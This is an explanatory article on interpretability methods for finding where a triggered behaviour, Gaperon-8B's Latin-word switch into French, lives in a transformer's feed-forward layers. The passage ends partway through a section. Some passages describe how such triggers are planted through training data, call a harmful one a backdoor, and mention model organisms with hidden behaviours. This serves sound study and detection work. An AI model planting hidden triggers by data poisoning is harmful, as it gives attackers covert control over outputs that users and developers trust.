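# Locating a behaviour switch in a transformer's feed-forward layers with frozen layers, counterfactual inputs and activation heatmaps

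## Feed-forward layers and conditional behaviour

A small feature of the input can strongly affect how a language model continues a text. Gaperon-8B, an open French-English model with eight billion parameters, normally continues an English passage in English, but it continues in French if the passage ends with three particular Latin words. Its developers deliberately trained this behaviour into it, and the technical report *Gaperon* (2025) gives a success rate of 98.9% on passages the model had not seen. A behaviour is conditional if the model shows it only when the input has a certain feature, which is called the trigger.

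A single layer, or a group of units within one, might control whether Gaperon-8B, a 32-layer model, writes in English or French. In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) found that the final feed-forward layer has the largest measured effect of any single component on the switch. That layer might determine the language, or it might only produce the French words after earlier layers have determined it.

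### Inside a transformer layer

A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The three Latin words become nine tokens. Each token position starts with a vector, a list of 4,096 numbers in Gaperon-8B, and every layer adds something to it. The running sum at a position is called the residual stream.

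A layer makes two additions. Attention moves information between positions: at each position it mixes in material from that position and from earlier ones, through several attention heads working in parallel. The feed-forward layer, or MLP (multilayer perceptron), then processes each position separately. Anderson, Wang and Visweswaran (2026), in *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering*, write the two updates for layer $\ell$ as

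$$h' = h^{(\ell-1)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(\ell)}\big(h^{(\ell-1)}\big)$$

$$h^{(\ell)} = h' + \mathrm{MLP}^{(\ell)}(h')$$

where $h^{(\ell-1)}$ is the residual stream on entry to the layer. The equations leave out normalisation, a rescaling of the vector.

The attention and feed-forward steps both add their output to the stream, so the stream after the last layer equals the token's starting vector plus the output of every attention step and every feed-forward layer. Researchers can therefore isolate the contribution of, say, the twentieth feed-forward layer, and delete it or replace it with its value from another run (activation patching) while the rest of the network still runs. However, these contributions are not independent. Each step's output depends on the stream so far, so a change in an early layer alters the input to every later one.

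The equations also show that a feed-forward layer cannot detect the whole trigger alone, because it processes one position at a time and the trigger spans nine. Attention must first combine information from those positions at a single position before a feed-forward layer there can respond to the complete trigger.

### Logits and the logit difference

After the last layer, the model multiplies the residual stream at the final position by the unembedding matrix, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a score, called a logit. Softmax then exponentiates the logits and divides each exponential by their sum to give the probability of each possible next token.

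To study a choice between two behaviours, researchers usually measure the logit difference, which is the model's score (logit) for one output minus its score for the other. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses this measure on subject-verb agreement, where "The parents" calls for "are" and "The parent" for "is". Suppose that after "The parents" the logit for "are" is 14 and the logit for "is" is 11. The difference is 3, so "are" is $e^3$, or about 20, times as probable as "is". If changing the subject to "The parent" brings the difference to −2, the model now favours "is", though by a smaller margin. Raising all logits by the same amount does not change the difference.

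A language has no single token to stand for it, so Kulumba and colleagues average over a set $F$ of French indicator tokens and a set $E$ of English ones:

$$\mathrm{LD} = \frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{t\in F}\mathrm{logit}(t) - \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{t\in E}\mathrm{logit}(t)$$

With three words per language and invented scores, the calculation runs as follows.

| Input | le, dans, est | French mean | the, in, is | English mean | Logit difference |
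|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With trigger | 9, 7, 8 | 8 | 3, 2, 1 | 2 | +6 |
| Without trigger | 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 4, 2, 3 | 3 | −1 |

The real figures are close to these. Over 100 prompts, Kulumba and colleagues measured a median of +5.5 with the trigger and −0.7 without it. When they scrambled the order of the nine trigger tokens, the median was −0.5, so the presence of the Latin tokens alone does not account for the switch.

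The model defaults to English on these prompts, even though a value of −0.7 on the averaged version looks like a near tie between the languages. The average gives every listed word the same weight, including words that would be poor continuations at that point in the sentence. It works well for comparing two runs on the same prompt, but less well for estimating how likely French is.

### Neurons and their write directions

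A feed-forward layer maps the residual stream vector to a wider set of units, called neurons, and then back to its original width. In the older design, each neuron takes the dot product of the residual stream vector with one input vector, sets negative results to zero (a function called ReLU), and multiplies a fixed output vector by the result.

Most recent open models use a gated design instead. *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) lists Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 among the models with its most common form, SwiGLU. A gated neuron has two input vectors, and Gerstner and Schütze (2026), in *GLUScope*, give the vector that it adds to the residual stream as

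$$\underbrace{\mathrm{Swish}(w_{\text{gate}}\cdot x)\,(w_{\text{in}}\cdot x)}_{\text{activation, one number}}\; w_{\text{out}}, \qquad \mathrm{Swish}(z)=\frac{z}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the normalised residual stream at that position. The neuron's activation varies with the input, but its write direction, the vector $w_{\text{out}}$, is fixed after training. The neuron can only add more or less of this vector. The layer's output is the sum of these additions over thousands of neurons.

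If a neuron's gate dot product is 2 and its other dot product is 3, Swish(2) is about 1.76, so the activation is about 5.3. If the other dot product is −3 instead, the activation is about −5.3 and the neuron subtracts its write direction. If the gate dot product is −4, Swish returns about −0.07 and the neuron contributes almost nothing.

Subtraction matters for conditional behaviour because one gated neuron can push towards French on one input and away from it on another. In the final layer of the open model OLMo-7B, one neuron's write direction closely matches the token "again", and from the weights alone Gerstner and Schütze expected its activation to be positive most of the time. But on some 20 million tokens of ordinary text, 67.7% of its activations combined a positive gate with a negative second product, so the neuron pushed against "again". Its link to the word was clearest in a rarer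 case (about 17%), where both products were negative and their signs cancelled, often on words such as "once". Ranking the neuron's largest positive and negative activations would not have revealed this link.

A neuron's write direction $w_{\text{out}}$ also links it to the logit difference. Ignoring normalisation, logits are a linear function of the final residual stream, so the neuron's direct contribution to the difference is its activation times a constant. To get this constant, subtract the average English row of the unembedding matrix from the average French row and take the dot product of the result with $w_{\text{out}}$. If the constant is 0.2 and the trigger raises the activation from 1 to 6, the direct contribution rises by 1.0. This calculation omits the neuron's effect through later layers, which may be most of its total effect if it is in an early layer.

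On subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, Arora and colleagues needed about a hundredth as many units to account for the model's choice when they used neuron activations instead of the coordinates of the feed-forward layer's output vector. They attribute this to the non-linear function acting on each neuron separately, which gives individual neurons a significance that individual output coordinates lack.

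### Why researchers looked to feed-forward layers

Much of the early interest in feed-forward layers goes back to *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020), now mainly of historical importance. These layers held about two-thirds of a typical transformer's parameters at the time, but most analysis had focused on attention. Geva, Schuster and colleagues proposed treating each neuron as a small memory. Its input vector is a key that matches some pattern in the text, and its output vector is a value that raises the scores of certain next tokens. If this is right, a feed-forward layer is an obvious place to look for a rule such as "after these Latin words, French".

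Geva and colleagues tested the idea on a 16-layer model with 4,096 neurons per layer. They chose 160 neurons at random, retrieved the 25 text fragments that activated each one most strongly, and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every neuron. Patterns in the lower layers were mostly superficial, such as a shared last word, while those in the upper layers more often concerned topic or meaning. The researchers then converted each neuron's output vector into a ranking of the vocabulary and checked whether the top token matched the word that followed the neuron's strongest fragment. The match rate was close to zero in the first ten layers and rose to 3.5% above them, compared with 0.0004% for a random guess.

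That is far above chance but still a small minority of neurons. The evidence is also correlational, since it concerns what neurons respond to, not how changing them affects the model's behaviour. Other results in the same paper count against the idea that a single memory or layer dictates the output. A typical input activated hundreds of neurons per layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top token differed from the top token of every single neuron in it. When a feed-forward layer did change the leading candidate in the residual stream, the new one was usually a compromise that neither the layer nor the residual stream had ranked first.

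The account has held up well enough for later work to build on it. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares these memories with the features that sparse autoencoders extract. Sparse autoencoders are auxiliary networks trained to break activations into more readable parts. But the switch may also involve attention. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) found that the attention heads most involved in the Gaperon models' trigger overlap with those that carry the output language in ordinary text.

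### How a conditional behaviour gets into a model

Developers first pretrain a model on a very large body of general text. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, more specific dataset. The simplest form updates every parameter, but developers can also update some layers and freeze the others.

*LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced an adapter that trains fewer parameters than full fine-tuning. It freezes a weight matrix $W_0$ and trains a small addition, so that the layer computes $W_0x + BAx$, where $A$ and $B$ are thin matrices. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million parameters, while a rank-16 adapter for it has 131,072, less than 1% as many.

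Hu and colleagues put adapters only on attention matrices. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* reports that adapters on feed-forward layers learn considerably better than attention adapters, even with about the same number of trainable parameters, and that combining the two brings no further gain. These results are evidence about where new behaviour is easy to install, but they don't show where a model keeps a behaviour it acquired without restrictions on which layers could change.

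Developers plant a trigger by adding training examples in which the trigger precedes the desired behaviour. For the French trigger, the Gaperon team used 25,600 English texts that contained the Latin words and then continued in French. Each text appeared once during pretraining. A trigger that an attacker plants this way for a harmful purpose is called a backdoor.

A model organism is a model that researchers deliberately give a known behaviour so that they can study it. The term comes from biology, where fruit flies and mice are used in a similar way. *AuditBench* (2026), for instance, instils hidden behaviours with rank-64 LoRA adapters. The experimenter knows what the behaviour is and when it should appear, but the organism may be easier or harder to interpret than a model that picked up the same behaviour naturally. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) found that interpretability depends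 strongly on how the organism was made, and that the ranking of training methods was not consistent across behaviours, model architectures and interpretability techniques.

### Two senses of freezing

Papers on this subject use "freezing" for two different operations. In activation freezing, the experimenter holds some components at recorded values while a trained model processes an input, so that a change elsewhere cannot pass through them. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) applies this inside gated feed-forward layers, holding either the gate factor or the other factor at its average over two paired inputs to find out which one carries the difference between the inputs.

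Weight freezing means keeping some parameters fixed during training while updating the rest. *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining* (2026) froze the first eight layers of a 22-layer French model during one phase of training to test whether a later benefit required changes in those layers. The activations of the frozen layers still varied with the input.

Activation freezing tests which components of the finished model carry the trigger's effect, while weight freezing tests which parameters have to change for training to produce the behaviour. The two methods can identify different layers. Suppose that a LoRA adapter on the tenth feed-forward layer is enough to teach a model the French response. The tenth layer can then evidently learn to start the switch, but the later layers that produce the French words keep their original weights, and freezing their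 activations could still abolish the response. The result also doesn't show that a model free to change all its weights would have used the tenth layer.

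## What it means for a layer to be a behaviour switch

Kulumba and colleagues linked the final feed-forward layer of Gaperon-8B to the switch into French, but a layer linked to a behaviour could be a detector, carrier, switch or readout. Each role needs its own definition and test. In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) observe that interpretability papers often describe purely correlational evidence in causal terms.

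### Detector, carrier, switch and readout

A detector is a component whose activation reliably differs between inputs with the trigger and inputs without it. The rest of the model may not use that difference. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026), for example, the activations of a Gemma model separated real entities from invented ones without error, yet the model fabricated answers about the invented ones most of the time.

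A carrier passes information about the condition to later components that use it, so changing the carrier's state changes the behaviour at least a little. Several carriers can work in parallel, each accounting for part of the effect.

A behaviour switch is a component whose state determines which of the two behaviours the model shows, whether or not the input contains the trigger. If the final feed-forward layer of Gaperon-8B were a switch, putting it in the state it has after the Latin words would make the model write French after any English passage. Restoring its ordinary state would keep the model writing English even after the Latin words. A component can be a detector or a carrier without being a switch, though every switch is both.

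A readout takes a signal that earlier components have already determined and converts it into output scores. Kulumba and colleagues assign this role to Gaperon-8B's final feed-forward layer. Ranking components by their direct contribution to the logits tends to pick out such late components and miss an earlier one that starts the process. In *How Alignment Routes*, Frank (2026) found this pattern for refusals.

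Thavarasa and Sukumar (2026), in *Test, then Route*, found these stages at different depths of Gemma-3-4B, an open model with 34 layers. Their prompts gave a rule (answer "dog" if a number is greater than 5, otherwise "cat"), eight examples and a new number. They ran the model on a prompt whose answer was "dog" and replaced the residual stream at the last position, one layer at a time, with its value from a second prompt. In the most informative cases, the second prompt reversed the rule, so the correct answer for a number greater than 5 was "cat". The model's answer stays "dog" if the copied vector holds whether the condition is true, and changes to "cat" if the vector holds the chosen word.

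At layers 20 to 22 the answer stayed "dog" almost every time. When the reversed prompt had a number of 5 or less, making its own answer "dog", the patched answer changed to "cat" in at least 97% of cases. The vector at these layers therefore held whether the condition was met, and later layers applied the original prompt's rule to it. From layer 23 the pattern reversed, with the answer changing in 99% of the first set of cases and 0% of the second, so by then the vector held the chosen word. Patching at the position of the number had the most effect at layers 14 and 15 and none by layer 20, which suggests that the model evaluates the condition there and then moves the result to the last position.

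The separation between condition and answer held in 17 of 18 combinations of three models and six languages. Because the researchers copied the whole residual stream, the experiment shows by which layer the information is present, but not which attention head or feed-forward layer added it.

### The two-by-two test

Researchers can test whether a component is a switch by varying the input and the component's state separately. Let $Y(x,m)$ be the behaviour score, such as the logit difference, when the input meets condition $x$ and the component's state comes from a run under condition $m$. A value of 1 means the trigger is present, and 0 means it is absent. The two combinations with $x = m$ are ordinary runs, while the other two require patching in the component's state from the opposite run.

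In the invented scores below, −1 represents an ordinary English continuation and +6 represents an ordinary French one. Each pair of columns is one two-by-two table.

| Input | Switch, state 0 | Switch, state 1 | Partial carrier, state 0 | Partial carrier, state 1 | Irrelevant, state 0 | Irrelevant, state 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Condition 0 | −1 | +6 | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Condition 1 | −1 | +6 | +3 | +6 | +6 | +6 |

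The two rows are identical for a switch because the score depends only on the component's state. An irrelevant component doesn't affect the score, so the two columns are identical. For the partial carrier, the score depends on both the component's state and the input.

Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, split the gap between the two ordinary runs into three parts:

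$$Y(1,1)-Y(0,0)=\underbrace{Y(0,1)-Y(0,0)}_{\text{this component}}+\underbrace{Y(1,0)-Y(0,0)}_{\text{everything else}}+\text{interaction}$$

$$\text{interaction}=Y(1,1)-Y(0,1)-Y(1,0)+Y(0,0)$$

The gap of 7 splits into 7 + 0 + 0 for the switch, 0 + 7 + 0 for the irrelevant component and 2 + 4 + 1 for the partial carrier. The partial carrier's third term, an interaction of 1, means that its effect depends on the rest of the model. Inserting its triggered state into an untriggered run adds 2 to the score, but removing that state from a triggered run subtracts 3.

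Interactions can be much larger. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes two extreme cases. In the first, the model produces French only if both this component and another are in their triggered states. Inserting the triggered state of one alone does nothing (−1), and removing it stops the French (also −1), so the interaction is +7. In the second, either component is enough, so inserting its triggered state produces French and removing it has no effect. The interaction is then −7. A researcher who patched in only one direction could judge either component decisive or irrelevant, depending on the direction.

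In real models, the two directions of patching can rank attention heads almost identically or very differently. Vaidvanathan and colleagues found a correlation of 0.996 between the two rankings on a subject-verb agreement task whose paired prompts differed by one word. In GPT-2 medium, the correlation fell as low as 0.15 on a task that asks who receives an object in a sentence.

The definition of a switch also implies that the component's state would have the same effect if earlier components changed. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, show that patching one component at a time generally cannot test this. They tested it directly for one pair of attention heads in GPT-2 small by changing the earlier head while holding the later head's output fixed. In the median run, the later head's effect changed by only 2.6% of its typical size.

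Measured rows will never be identical, so the researcher has to decide how close is close enough, preferably in advance. Thavarasa and Sukumar, for instance, set their thresholds before running the full set of experiments.

### Seven claims of increasing strength

Suppose that a paper links a feed-forward layer to a conditional behaviour. It might be making any of these claims:

1. The layer's activity differs with the condition.
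2. Changing the layer changes the behaviour.
3. The layer is necessary: without it, the behaviour disappears.
4. The layer is sufficient: its triggered state produces the behaviour on an input without the trigger.
5. The layer is specific to this behaviour: intervening on it leaves other behaviours largely intact.
6. No other place in the model does as well.
7. The decision arises in this layer, which does not merely pass on a decision from earlier.

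The order roughly reflects how much evidence each claim needs. The claims do not necessarily imply one another, since a component can be sufficient without being necessary, or necessary without being sufficient.

Researchers need an intervention to show that a layer affects a behaviour, and not only that it holds information related to it. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) studied counting and found that the count could be read from the activations at every depth of six models. Shifting the part of the activations that encoded the count changed the answer in only three of them, and only from the middle layers onwards.

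*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines a component as necessary for a behaviour if removing it makes the behaviour disappear, and sufficient if the behaviour occurs when only that component is active. Researchers usually test necessity by ablation, which sets a component's contribution to zero, to its average or to a value from another input. They test sufficiency by patching, which is a weaker test than the definition requires because the rest of the network keeps running and may supply much of what the behaviour needs.

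Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, shows that promising evidence can fall well short of establishing a switch. In Qwen2.5-7B, ablating five attention heads lowered the log-probability of correct answers to sums with clock times by 1.875, compared with at most 0.486 on other tasks. Restoring the leading head's normal activation over the prompt reversed 82% of the drop. This head might therefore have carried the signal for whether to add or subtract.

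Quirke then copied its activation from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt, and the log-probability of the addition answer rose by 1.209. But copying the activation from another subtraction prompt, as a control, raised it by 1.338. The patch had moved general context, which would have looked like a transfer of addition without the control.

Specificity also needs a comparison. *CRANE* (2026) counts a set of neurons as specific to a language only if intervening on them harms performance in that language disproportionately more than in others. Such comparisons can mislead when accuracy on one task is already near zero, because it has little room to fall and the task will look unharmed. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) warns of this floor effect and that apparent task specificity can fail to replicate on new examples. To show that no other location works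 as well, a researcher must run the same test on the alternatives, including groups of components.

The last claim is the hardest to establish. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, point out that a component can look decisive because it collects or amplifies signals from earlier layers. They took a model fine-tuned to follow instructions and copied the weights of single components into its base model, keeping the input the same. This traced the acquired behaviour back to early components, which sent signals to attention heads in the middle layers. Those heads passed signals to later components that carried out the instruction.

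### A site that passes trivially

Sufficiency cannot identify a switch, because the whole residual stream at the last position, after the last layer, is sufficient for every next-token behaviour, including refusals and arithmetic. The model computes its next-token logits from this vector alone. If a researcher copies the vector from a triggered run of Gaperon-8B into an untriggered one, the model must predict the same next token as in the triggered run.

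The vector also passes the full two-by-two test, with scores of −1 and +6 in both rows. It is necessary and sufficient, but this follows from the architecture and would be true of any trigger in any transformer of this kind. The two-by-two pattern is therefore a minimum requirement for a switch. The vector fails on specificity because it is equally sufficient for everything. It also fails on the origin of the decision because it only sums what earlier components have written.

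The problem extends to earlier layers. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes the residual stream at the last position as a full bottleneck, because every update to that position passes through it. In *Look Before You Leap* (2023), patching in the whole stream from another input after layer 27 of Pythia-2.8B, a 32-layer model, amounted to hard-coding that input's answer. Patches in the middle layers were more informative. With these, the model answered the other input's question using the original input's text, so the copied vector held the question but not yet the answer.

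Even an informative patch of this kind shows only the latest layer at which the decision could arise. *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* (2024) studied whether a model answers from a given text or from its own prior knowledge. Patching the whole residual stream of Llama-3.1-8B suggested that the choice was in place after layer 16, but could not show that attention in layers 13 to 16 had brought the choice into the stream.

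A single feed-forward layer is a less trivial candidate, because its output is only one term in the sum. But a late layer can pass a test of sufficiency because of what earlier layers computed. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination. Patching in the neuron's normal activation restores "Prize" even when the head still receives random words, because that activation already includes the head's contribution. Prompts that set the condition against the answer, such as Thavarasa and Sukumar's reversed rules, can help identify a late component that only holds the chosen word.

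### Repeated-word counting as a test case

Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, attributes a counting error to single feed-forward layers. The main prompt asks how many times a word appears in a list of ten copies separated by spaces. Two of the five small open models tested answer correctly. Of the other three, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B answer "8", and Llama-3.2-3B answers "14". Llama-3.2-1B answers correctly when the list contains ten different words or repeats the digit "1" or "0" instead of a word. Venkatesh got identical answers across ten random seeds, but the repeats add no evidence because the study always took the highest-scoring token, which makes the output deterministic.

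The study reads the residual stream in two ways. The logit lens applies the final normalisation and unembedding matrix partway through the network, which shows what the model would predict if it stopped there. The linear probe is a regression trained to predict the number of repeated words from the stream.

In the 16-layer Llama-3.2-1B, the top number on the logit lens is "12" on entry to layer 14 and after the attention step, but "8" after the feed-forward layer. Yet the probe recovers the true count at layer 14 with an $R^2$ of 0.997, where 1 is perfect. Venkatesh concludes that the model has the right count and that the feed-forward layer overwrites it.

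That conclusion goes somewhat beyond the measurements. The number that layer 14 displaces on the logit lens is "12", which is also wrong. The probe shows that the count is decodable, but not that the model would otherwise have used it. Venkatesh also trained the probe on only 13 prompts, in which the count rises with prompt length, so the probe may have learned to detect length rather than the count.

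*List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues, 2026) reports more data on a related task, counting the items in a bracketed list. When the seven models tested answered wrongly, probes still recovered the true count in 85–96% of cases, compared with about 7% for probes trained on shuffled labels.

Venkatesh then ablated the suspected layers, with these answers:

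| Words in the list | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B model, normal | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 1B model, layer 14 set to zero | 7 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 16 | 16 |
| 3B model, layer 26 set to zero | 8 | 8 | 14 | 10 | 14 | 14 |
| 3B model, layer 26 set to an average | 8 | 9 | 11 | 11 | 13 | 14 |

With ten words, the logit lens shows layer 14 of the 1B model writing "8", but the model still answers "8" when that layer is ablated. Some other part of the network must also be able to produce the answer. With twelve or fifteen words, the ablation replaces one wrong answer with another, and with eight words it makes a correct answer wrong. Layer 14 clearly affects the output at some lengths, but it is not necessary for the error the study was meant to explain.

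In the 28-layer 3B model, several feed-forward layers push the answer in different directions. With ten words, layer 11 brings "14" to the top of the logit lens and layer 12 removes it. Layer 22 writes "14" again, the correct "10" moves to the top in layer 24, and layer 26 restores "14". Setting layer 26 to zero moves the logits towards the correct answer, but the model still answers "14".

The average in the last row of the table comes from lists of different words. This ablation is closer to the two-by-two test than zeroing is, because it gives layer 26 a state from the other condition. With ten repeated words, the model's answer becomes "11", the same wrong answer it gives for ten different words. A switch would behave this way, but one prompt is weak evidence.

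The 3B model counts ten words correctly if commas, line breaks or vertical bars separate them. Layer 26 adds 1.75 to the logit difference in favour of the wrong answer when spaces separate the words, and subtracts between 2.1 and 4.1 with the other separators. Like any feed-forward layer, layer 26 depends on attention to bring information about the separators to the last position.

Venkatesh also places the trigger upstream of layer 26, but on different evidence. For two wordings of the question, "10" is the top-ranked number before layer 26, and the layer changes it to "14" for only one of them. However, the residual stream contains much more than its top-ranked number, so layer 26 could still be where information about the format first turns into a preference for "14".

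| Claim | Layer 14 in the 1B model | Layer 26 in the 3B model |
|---|---|---|
| Activity differs with the condition | Yes, on the logit lens | Yes |
| Changing it changes the behaviour | At some list lengths | Yes |
| Necessary | No, with ten words | Depends on the type of ablation |
| Sufficient | No test | No test |
| Specific to this behaviour | Doubtful: ablation spoils a correct answer | No test |
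| No other place does as well | No test | Doubtful: layers 11 and 22 also write "14" |
| The decision arises there | No evidence | Open: the format information comes from earlier |

Ait Hou and colleagues give further reason to doubt specificity. They multiplied the output of a late feed-forward layer by −0.5 to correct a common error, in which models give an even number for a list of odd length. This fixed 20% of the errors in Qwen2.5-32B but only 5.5% in Gemma 2 27B, which makes the same kind of mistake. In Qwen, the change corrected 84 answers but made 182 correct ones wrong.

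A patch in the opposite direction would test whether layer 26 is sufficient in the 3B model. The experimenter would record the layer's output on ten words separated by spaces, then insert it into a run on the same words separated by commas, which the model normally counts correctly. If layer 26 is a switch, the model's answer should change from "10" to "14".

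## Building counterfactual input pairs

The proposed test of layer 26 uses ten words separated by spaces and the same ten words separated by commas. These inputs form a counterfactual pair, which should differ only in the condition under study, here the separator. But commas are usually separate tokens, which makes the second list longer as well. If patching layer 26 changed the answer, the layer might be responding to the separator or to the length. Any other unintended difference between the inputs would add another possible explanation.

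### What to change and what to hold constant

The choice of pair determines what a patching experiment can find. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Pairing it with "The Louvre is in" locates the components that deal with the landmark, while pairing it with an Italian version locates those that store the language of the prompt. The experiment misses components that do the same thing on both inputs, even if the model's output depends heavily on them.

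The two inputs should have the same number of tokens, with the condition at the same positions. Patching usually copies a vector from one position to the same position in the other run, so one extra token misaligns everything after it. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for methods that locate mechanisms, uses only names that form a single token in every model it tests. Topic and format should also stay fixed. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, changes a fact or a rule in the prompt but keeps the format and length the same.

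The two inputs must also produce different behaviour, which the researcher should check by running the model on both. Kulumba and colleagues found that Gaperon-8B's trigger of three Latin words still works at least 96% of the time in four of the five other word orders, so most pairs made by reordering the words would compare two triggered inputs.

### Four ways to remove a condition

Researchers can remove the Gaperon trigger in several ways, each of which changes something else as well.

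| Method | Counterfactual input | What else changes |
|---|---|---|
| Swap | Three other Latin words | The identity of the words |
| Delete | The passage without the trigger | Length, the final token and the presence of any Latin |
| Scramble | The nine trigger tokens in random order | Whether the tokens form words |
| Add noise | Random numbers in the trigger tokens' starting vectors | The input no longer corresponds to any text |

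Deleting the trigger gives the most natural text, but the model then predicts the next word from an ordinary English token, so a neuron that responds to any Latin ending would look like a trigger neuron. Swapping the trigger for a fake Latin one avoids this. Lasnier and colleagues wrote ten fakes for each target language, each with the same total number of tokens and the same number of tokens per word as the real trigger. Using ten averages out the quirks of any single fake.

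Scrambling keeps the same tokens but breaks up the words, so a neuron that responds to intact Latin words would still activate differently on the two inputs.

### Noise against token replacement

The main comparison of noise and swapping is *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023), which tested both on factual recall in GPT-2 XL, using 145 pairs of prompts. Zhang and Nanda corrupted the subject of each prompt, such as the name of a landmark, and then restored the original feed-forward activations at the subject's last token, five adjacent layers at a time.

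With noise, the effect peaked clearly around layer 16, as in earlier work that located factual recall in these layers. Across different window sizes, this peak was two to five times as high as the one produced by swapping the subject for a similar one. Restoring one layer at a time gave only a weak peak even with noise, so the experiment is poor evidence that any single feed-forward layer is decisive. On some arithmetic tasks in another model, however, swapping gave a sharper peak than noise.

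A second experiment suggests why the methods give different results. GPT-2 small completes "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary", partly through attention heads that copy a name to the output. On normal prompts, these heads gave "Mary" an average attention weight of 0.58. Replacing the second "John" with "Mary" made "John" the right answer, and the heads shifted their attention to "John". Adding noise to the second "John" instead split their attention between the names, with weights of 0.26 and 0.21. The noise removed the information about who was giving the book, but it also disrupted the heads that use it.

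Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative. They recommend swapping tokens where possible and using noise only when no suitable replacement has the right number of tokens. They also recommend trying changes to different tokens. Changing the second "John" revealed only one of the three main name-copying heads, while changing the first two names revealed all three with almost every method.

Current practice largely follows this advice. Heimersheim and Nanda wrote in 2024 that researchers had rarely used noise in recent work. Mueller and colleagues supply fixed counterfactual inputs for every example, and *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a competition that kept them. But Kulumba and colleagues still used noise, replacing the trigger's starting vectors with it and averaging over five random draws. Their estimate for Gaperon-8B's final feed-forward layer depends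 on this method.

*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) also found that changing the amount of noise changed which components appeared important in GPT-2 small. An estimate based on noise is therefore more convincing if it holds at several noise levels and with a swapped trigger.

### Choosing the output measure

The researcher must also decide which number to compare across the pair. The probability of the right answer exaggerates some effects and hides others, though it seems a natural choice. The same increase of 2 in an answer's logit can raise its probability from 0.2% to 1.5% or from 27% to 73%.

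This affected where the feed-forward layers of GPT-2 XL seemed to matter. With swapped subjects, Zhang and Nanda found that the total effect at the subject's last token was 4.33 times the effect at its middle tokens when they measured probability, but only 1.22 times when they measured the logit difference.

Measuring probability can also miss components that work against a behaviour. In the task with John and Mary, swapping reduced the average probability of the original answer to 0.03, so a patch could lower it by at most 0.03 on average. One head known to suppress the right name lowered it by 0.022, too little to stand out from the other heads. The head did stand out when the effect was measured by logit difference.

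Zhang and Nanda therefore recommend the logit difference, and their results led Mueller and colleagues to adopt it. The metric can still mislead, because a patch that damages the model tends to even out all the logits. In Gaperon-8B, a patch that made every logit equal would raise the difference from its untriggered median of −0.7 to 0. This would appear to close about 11% of the gap to the triggered value of +5.5, even though the model would be no better at French. Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the two terms of the difference separately.

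### A clean pair: Bob and Alice

Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*, studied how the order of training data affects the results of later fine-tuning. In one experiment, they trained four-layer transformers on invented personal profiles. Rules connected some details, so that in the paper's example anyone named Bob must be a builder. Some profiles broke these rules, but a final round of fine-tuning used only profiles that followed them.

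The test pair was "This person is named Bob and works as a" and the same prompt with "Alice", to whom the rule does not apply. Each name is a single token, so the prompts have the same length and differ at one position.

The researchers recorded the output of the attention step at the final token of the Bob prompt and copied it into the Alice prompt, one layer at a time. Copying it at the first layer substantially raised the probability of "builder", while copying it at later layers had smaller effects. Ungrammatical answers did not become more common, which is evidence that the patch had not simply damaged the model. The first-layer effect was larger in models that had seen few rule-breaking profiles early in training than in models that had seen a constant share of them.

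Only the name differs between the prompts, so the first-layer patch can only have moved information derived from the name. That information could be "Bob" or "builder", and this pair does not show which. The patch also replaced attention outputs, so it does not show which feed-forward layer, if any, applies the rule.

Another experiment in the same paper did involve a feed-forward layer. Two-layer models had to copy either the first or the last symbol of a string, depending on which rule the four worked examples in the prompt followed. For the counterfactual, Bruijns and colleagues changed the answers in the examples to follow the other rule and left everything else unchanged. They then restored the original input to the second feed-forward layer.

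This recovered 89% of the lost accuracy on copying the last symbol in models trained mostly on that task early on, but only 0.1% in models trained on an equal mix throughout. The same kind of pair can therefore point to different components in models that perform the same task. Even in the first group, the choice probably did not arise in this layer, because, according to the researchers, first-layer attention had already written the answer into the residual stream.

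### A bad pair and its repair

Suppose that a researcher looks for trigger neurons in Gaperon-8B by comparing a French passage that ends in the real trigger with an English passage that ends in a fake one. The model continues the first in French and the second in English, so the pair seems to work. But the first passage would lead to French even without the trigger. Invented activations for three neurons show the problem:

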